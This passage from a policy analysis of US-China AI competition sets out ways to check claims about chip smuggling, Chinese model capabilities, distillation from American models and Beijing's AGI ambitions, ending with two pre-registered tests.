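Nvidia and server makers such as Supermicro and Dell hold the sales records. The Bureau of Industry and Security can ask for them, but it needs cooperation from foreign governments to inspect sites abroad. An audit also cannot show where a missing chip went. The owner may have resold it legally, stored it or thrown it away.

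### Trials, testimony and informants

Trials can make public the shipping records, payments and messages that investigators would otherwise keep secret, but only for smugglers who have been caught. Epoch AI notes that one arrest can reveal years of earlier shipments, which is why it assumed a higher detection rate for chips than for some other kinds of smuggling. Wally Liaw's trial in the Supermicro case, reportedly due in March 2027, may show how many of the servers reached China, although the jury doesn't have to decide the number.

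Huang's testimony on 1 December, when he answered questions from two House committees for 11 hours, was less informative. He said he had seen reports of chip smuggling and did not deny it. Tangermann wrote in *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (2026) that Huang had admitted that Nvidia itself smuggled chips, but the remarks quoted in the article don't support that. Huang also said "I do not recall" or "I don't know" about once per page of the transcript. The committees' summary in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) counts 138 uses of the first phrase and 122 of the second.

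Documents would be more useful than Huang's memory. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has asked for letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned Nvidia. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The letters could show what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed, but sales and shipping records would do more to establish how many chips are missing.

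Informants could reveal schemes that investigators have missed. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report smuggling, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). The House has not passed it. Grunewald and Fist suggested modelling such rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. If large rewards brought in few new cases over several years, the highest smuggling estimates would look less plausible.

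### Satellite images and electricity

Analysts can estimate a data centre's computing power by measuring its cooling equipment in satellite images. The equipment's size limits how much heat the building can remove, and therefore how much electricity its chips can use. Epoch AI used this method for Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. Other researchers can repeat the work because companies sell satellite images.

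The result depends heavily on which chips are inside. An H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, while a B200 uses about 1.8 and a Huawei 910C about 1.5. With 100 megawatts for its servers, a data centre could therefore run very different amounts of computing power:

| Chips inside | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910C | 67,000 | 53,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 77,000 | 77,000 |
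| Nvidia B200 | 56,000 | 139,000 |

Images also cannot show who is using the chips or whether every rack is full. They are most useful for checking claims about one enormous site, such as a claim that a single Chinese laboratory secretly runs a million H100s. Those chips would need more than a gigawatt of power, which would be difficult to hide.

National electricity statistics are too broad to settle the smuggling estimates. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range differ by 1.3 million H100e, which would use about 1.7 gigawatts if all the chips were H100s running constantly. The International Energy Agency estimated that China's data centres used about 100 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of more than 11 gigawatts. An error in the estimate for ordinary data centres could easily hide the difference. Grid companies have figures for individual buildings, but they don't publish them.

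### Taking Huawei's chips apart

A laboratory can open a chip and examine its circuits under an electron microscope. Manufacturers build transistors in slightly different ways, so the laboratory can tell whether TSMC or SMIC made the chip and who made its memory. TechInsights used this method to find foreign parts in some 910Cs.

Teardowns could now help identify the source of the memory in Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT. If a laboratory opened 30 randomly chosen chips and found only Chinese memory, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of all 950DTs contained foreign memory. But laboratories usually examine only the few chips they happen to obtain, which may all come from one shipment.

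Teardowns also cannot show how many TSMC dies Huawei obtained. Patel and colleagues estimated more than 2.9 million, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* repeated an allegation of more than 2 million chips. TSMC's production records for Sophgo, the intermediary, would be far better evidence of the number.

### Repeating the same tests of Chinese models

Open-weight models make independent testing easier because a laboratory can keep a copy of the exact model and run it on its own machines, without showing the developer the test questions. Testing through the developer's website or API sends the questions to the developer, which could use them to train its next model.

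Government testers have already used these methods, but they have published results irregularly and with different comparisons. Part of the change in headlines between July and September 2026 came from the choice of American model. A fixed schedule would prevent a repeat. Every three months, testers could run the best Chinese open-weight model and the best public American models on the same private tasks. They would need to replace tasks that leaked or became too easy, while keeping enough old ones to compare results over time.

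The measurements are already fairly precise. The best American models gained about 460 points on CAISI's scale in eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so the 28-point margin of error for each model equals about two weeks of progress. But the choice of tests can change the result by several months, so testers should publish separate results for each field and fix the weights in advance. They should also publish their settings, which made a large difference to GLM-5.3's score in the Japanese test.

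Outsiders cannot test secret models, so their test results show only the minimum that Chinese and American developers can do. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, outsiders would lose much of their best evidence of China's progress.

### Measuring how much Chinese developers copied

OpenAI and Anthropic could let an outside examiner inspect the account logs behind their accusations under a confidentiality agreement. The examiner would check the links to Chinese companies and publish the number of tokens each company received. These counts would replace the guesses Lambert had to make from Anthropic's count of exchanges. The logs could also show how much of the traffic was ordinary programming, but they would not show what a developer did with the answers, since only the developer has complete records of its training data.

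Controlled experiments could measure how much a model gains from training on an American model's answers. Researchers would train one copy of a model on those answers and another on equally good data from other sources, then compare the two on held-out tests. DeepSeek ran a similar comparison using Qwen, but that model was much smaller than the ones in dispute.

A larger experiment would be affordable. DeepSeek released the pre-trained version of V3, from before it was turned into an assistant, so outsiders can start from that. Fine-tuning it on 20 billion tokens would take about 3,600 H800 hours, or roughly $7,200 at $2 an hour, if each token needed as much compute as in pre-training. The answers would cost up to $1 million at the $50 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Fable. The comparison copy might cost more if researchers trained it by reinforcement learning.

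V3's pre-training data already included some AI-generated text, so neither copy would be free of other models' influence. The researchers would also need the American company's permission. Still, a large difference between the copies would support the claim that distillation explains much of China's progress, and a small one would weaken it.

### Looking for evidence of Beijing's aims

Budgets can show whether a government is funding its stated goals. A crash programme to build AGI would probably need a large and rapid increase in spending on computing power, but Beijing could pay through state companies or local investment funds instead of the national budget. Procurement records are more detailed, and researchers can search them for state institutes buying unusual numbers of chips, or for contracts that require progress towards general ability. However, the Chinese military and security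 services can leave their most sensitive purchases out of public databases.

Chinese-language policy documents may give clearer evidence of priorities if researchers read them in the original. Translators can render *tongyong rengong zhineng* as "AGI" or "general-purpose AI", and that choice can make the same plan sound like a race or like industrial policy. A document that gave officials a deadline for building a system able to do nearly all mental work would be much stronger evidence than another mention of the term.

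US intelligence agencies can also draw on intercepted messages and human sources. In their 2025 annual threat assessment, they judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The agencies use "almost certainly" for probabilities of at least 95%. They also wrote that China was pursuing AI for surveillance, health care, scientific research and weapons. In the 2026 assessment, they called China the most capable US competitor in AI, again wrote that it aimed to take the lead by 2030, and emphasised how widely it was adopting AI at home and promoting it abroad.

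Both public assessments make serious judgements about China's ambition, but neither describes a crash programme to reach AGI first. A country could become the most influential AI power by selling cheap, useful models around the world. The 2030 date also matches the State Council's public 2017 plan, so it need not have come from secret sources. The public versions omit most of the underlying evidence, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much the assessments add to what Beijing has announced.

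Declassified intelligence could eventually settle whether China's leaders have ordered a race to AGI, as satellite evidence settled the argument over the missile gap. US records are generally declassified automatically after 25 years, so many from 2025 would stay secret until about 2050. The government can publish a judgement much sooner if it removes details that would expose sources. It would help to know what the agencies believe, how confident they are, and whether any agency disagrees.

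### Two tests set in advance

People can interpret almost any result as support for what they already believe, so it helps to agree beforehand on what would change their minds. Two of the open claims are specific enough for this. In the tests below, the smuggling audit would cover advanced Nvidia chips sold outside the United States and China in 2024 and 2025, and auditors would extrapolate from the sites they visited to those they did not. The capability test would follow the quarterly schedule and measure the lag from the date a public American model first reached the Chinese model's level.

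| Worst-case claim | Result that would count against it | Result that would count for it |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers brought more than 1 million H100e into China by the end of 2025 | Fewer than 300,000 H100e are missing | More than 1 million H100e are missing, and investigators trace most of a random sample of them to China |
| The American lead in general ability is nearly gone | The lag is at least six months in two tests in a row | The lag is under two months in two tests in a row |

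The standard for confirming the claim is higher because chips the audit finds missing may not have gone to China. Even the low result would not rule out the high estimates, since smugglers can also buy chips inside the United States, as a Californian businessman allegedly did. Auditors would have to check large American resales separately to rule those estimates out. A result between 300,000 and 1 million would be consistent with Epoch AI's median.

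Requiring two capability tests in a row would stop one unusually good or bad release from deciding the matter. Kimi K3's lag of about five months on Epoch AI's index would have fallen between the two thresholds. A lag of under two months would be much harder to dismiss if American, British and Japanese testers each found it with their own private questions.
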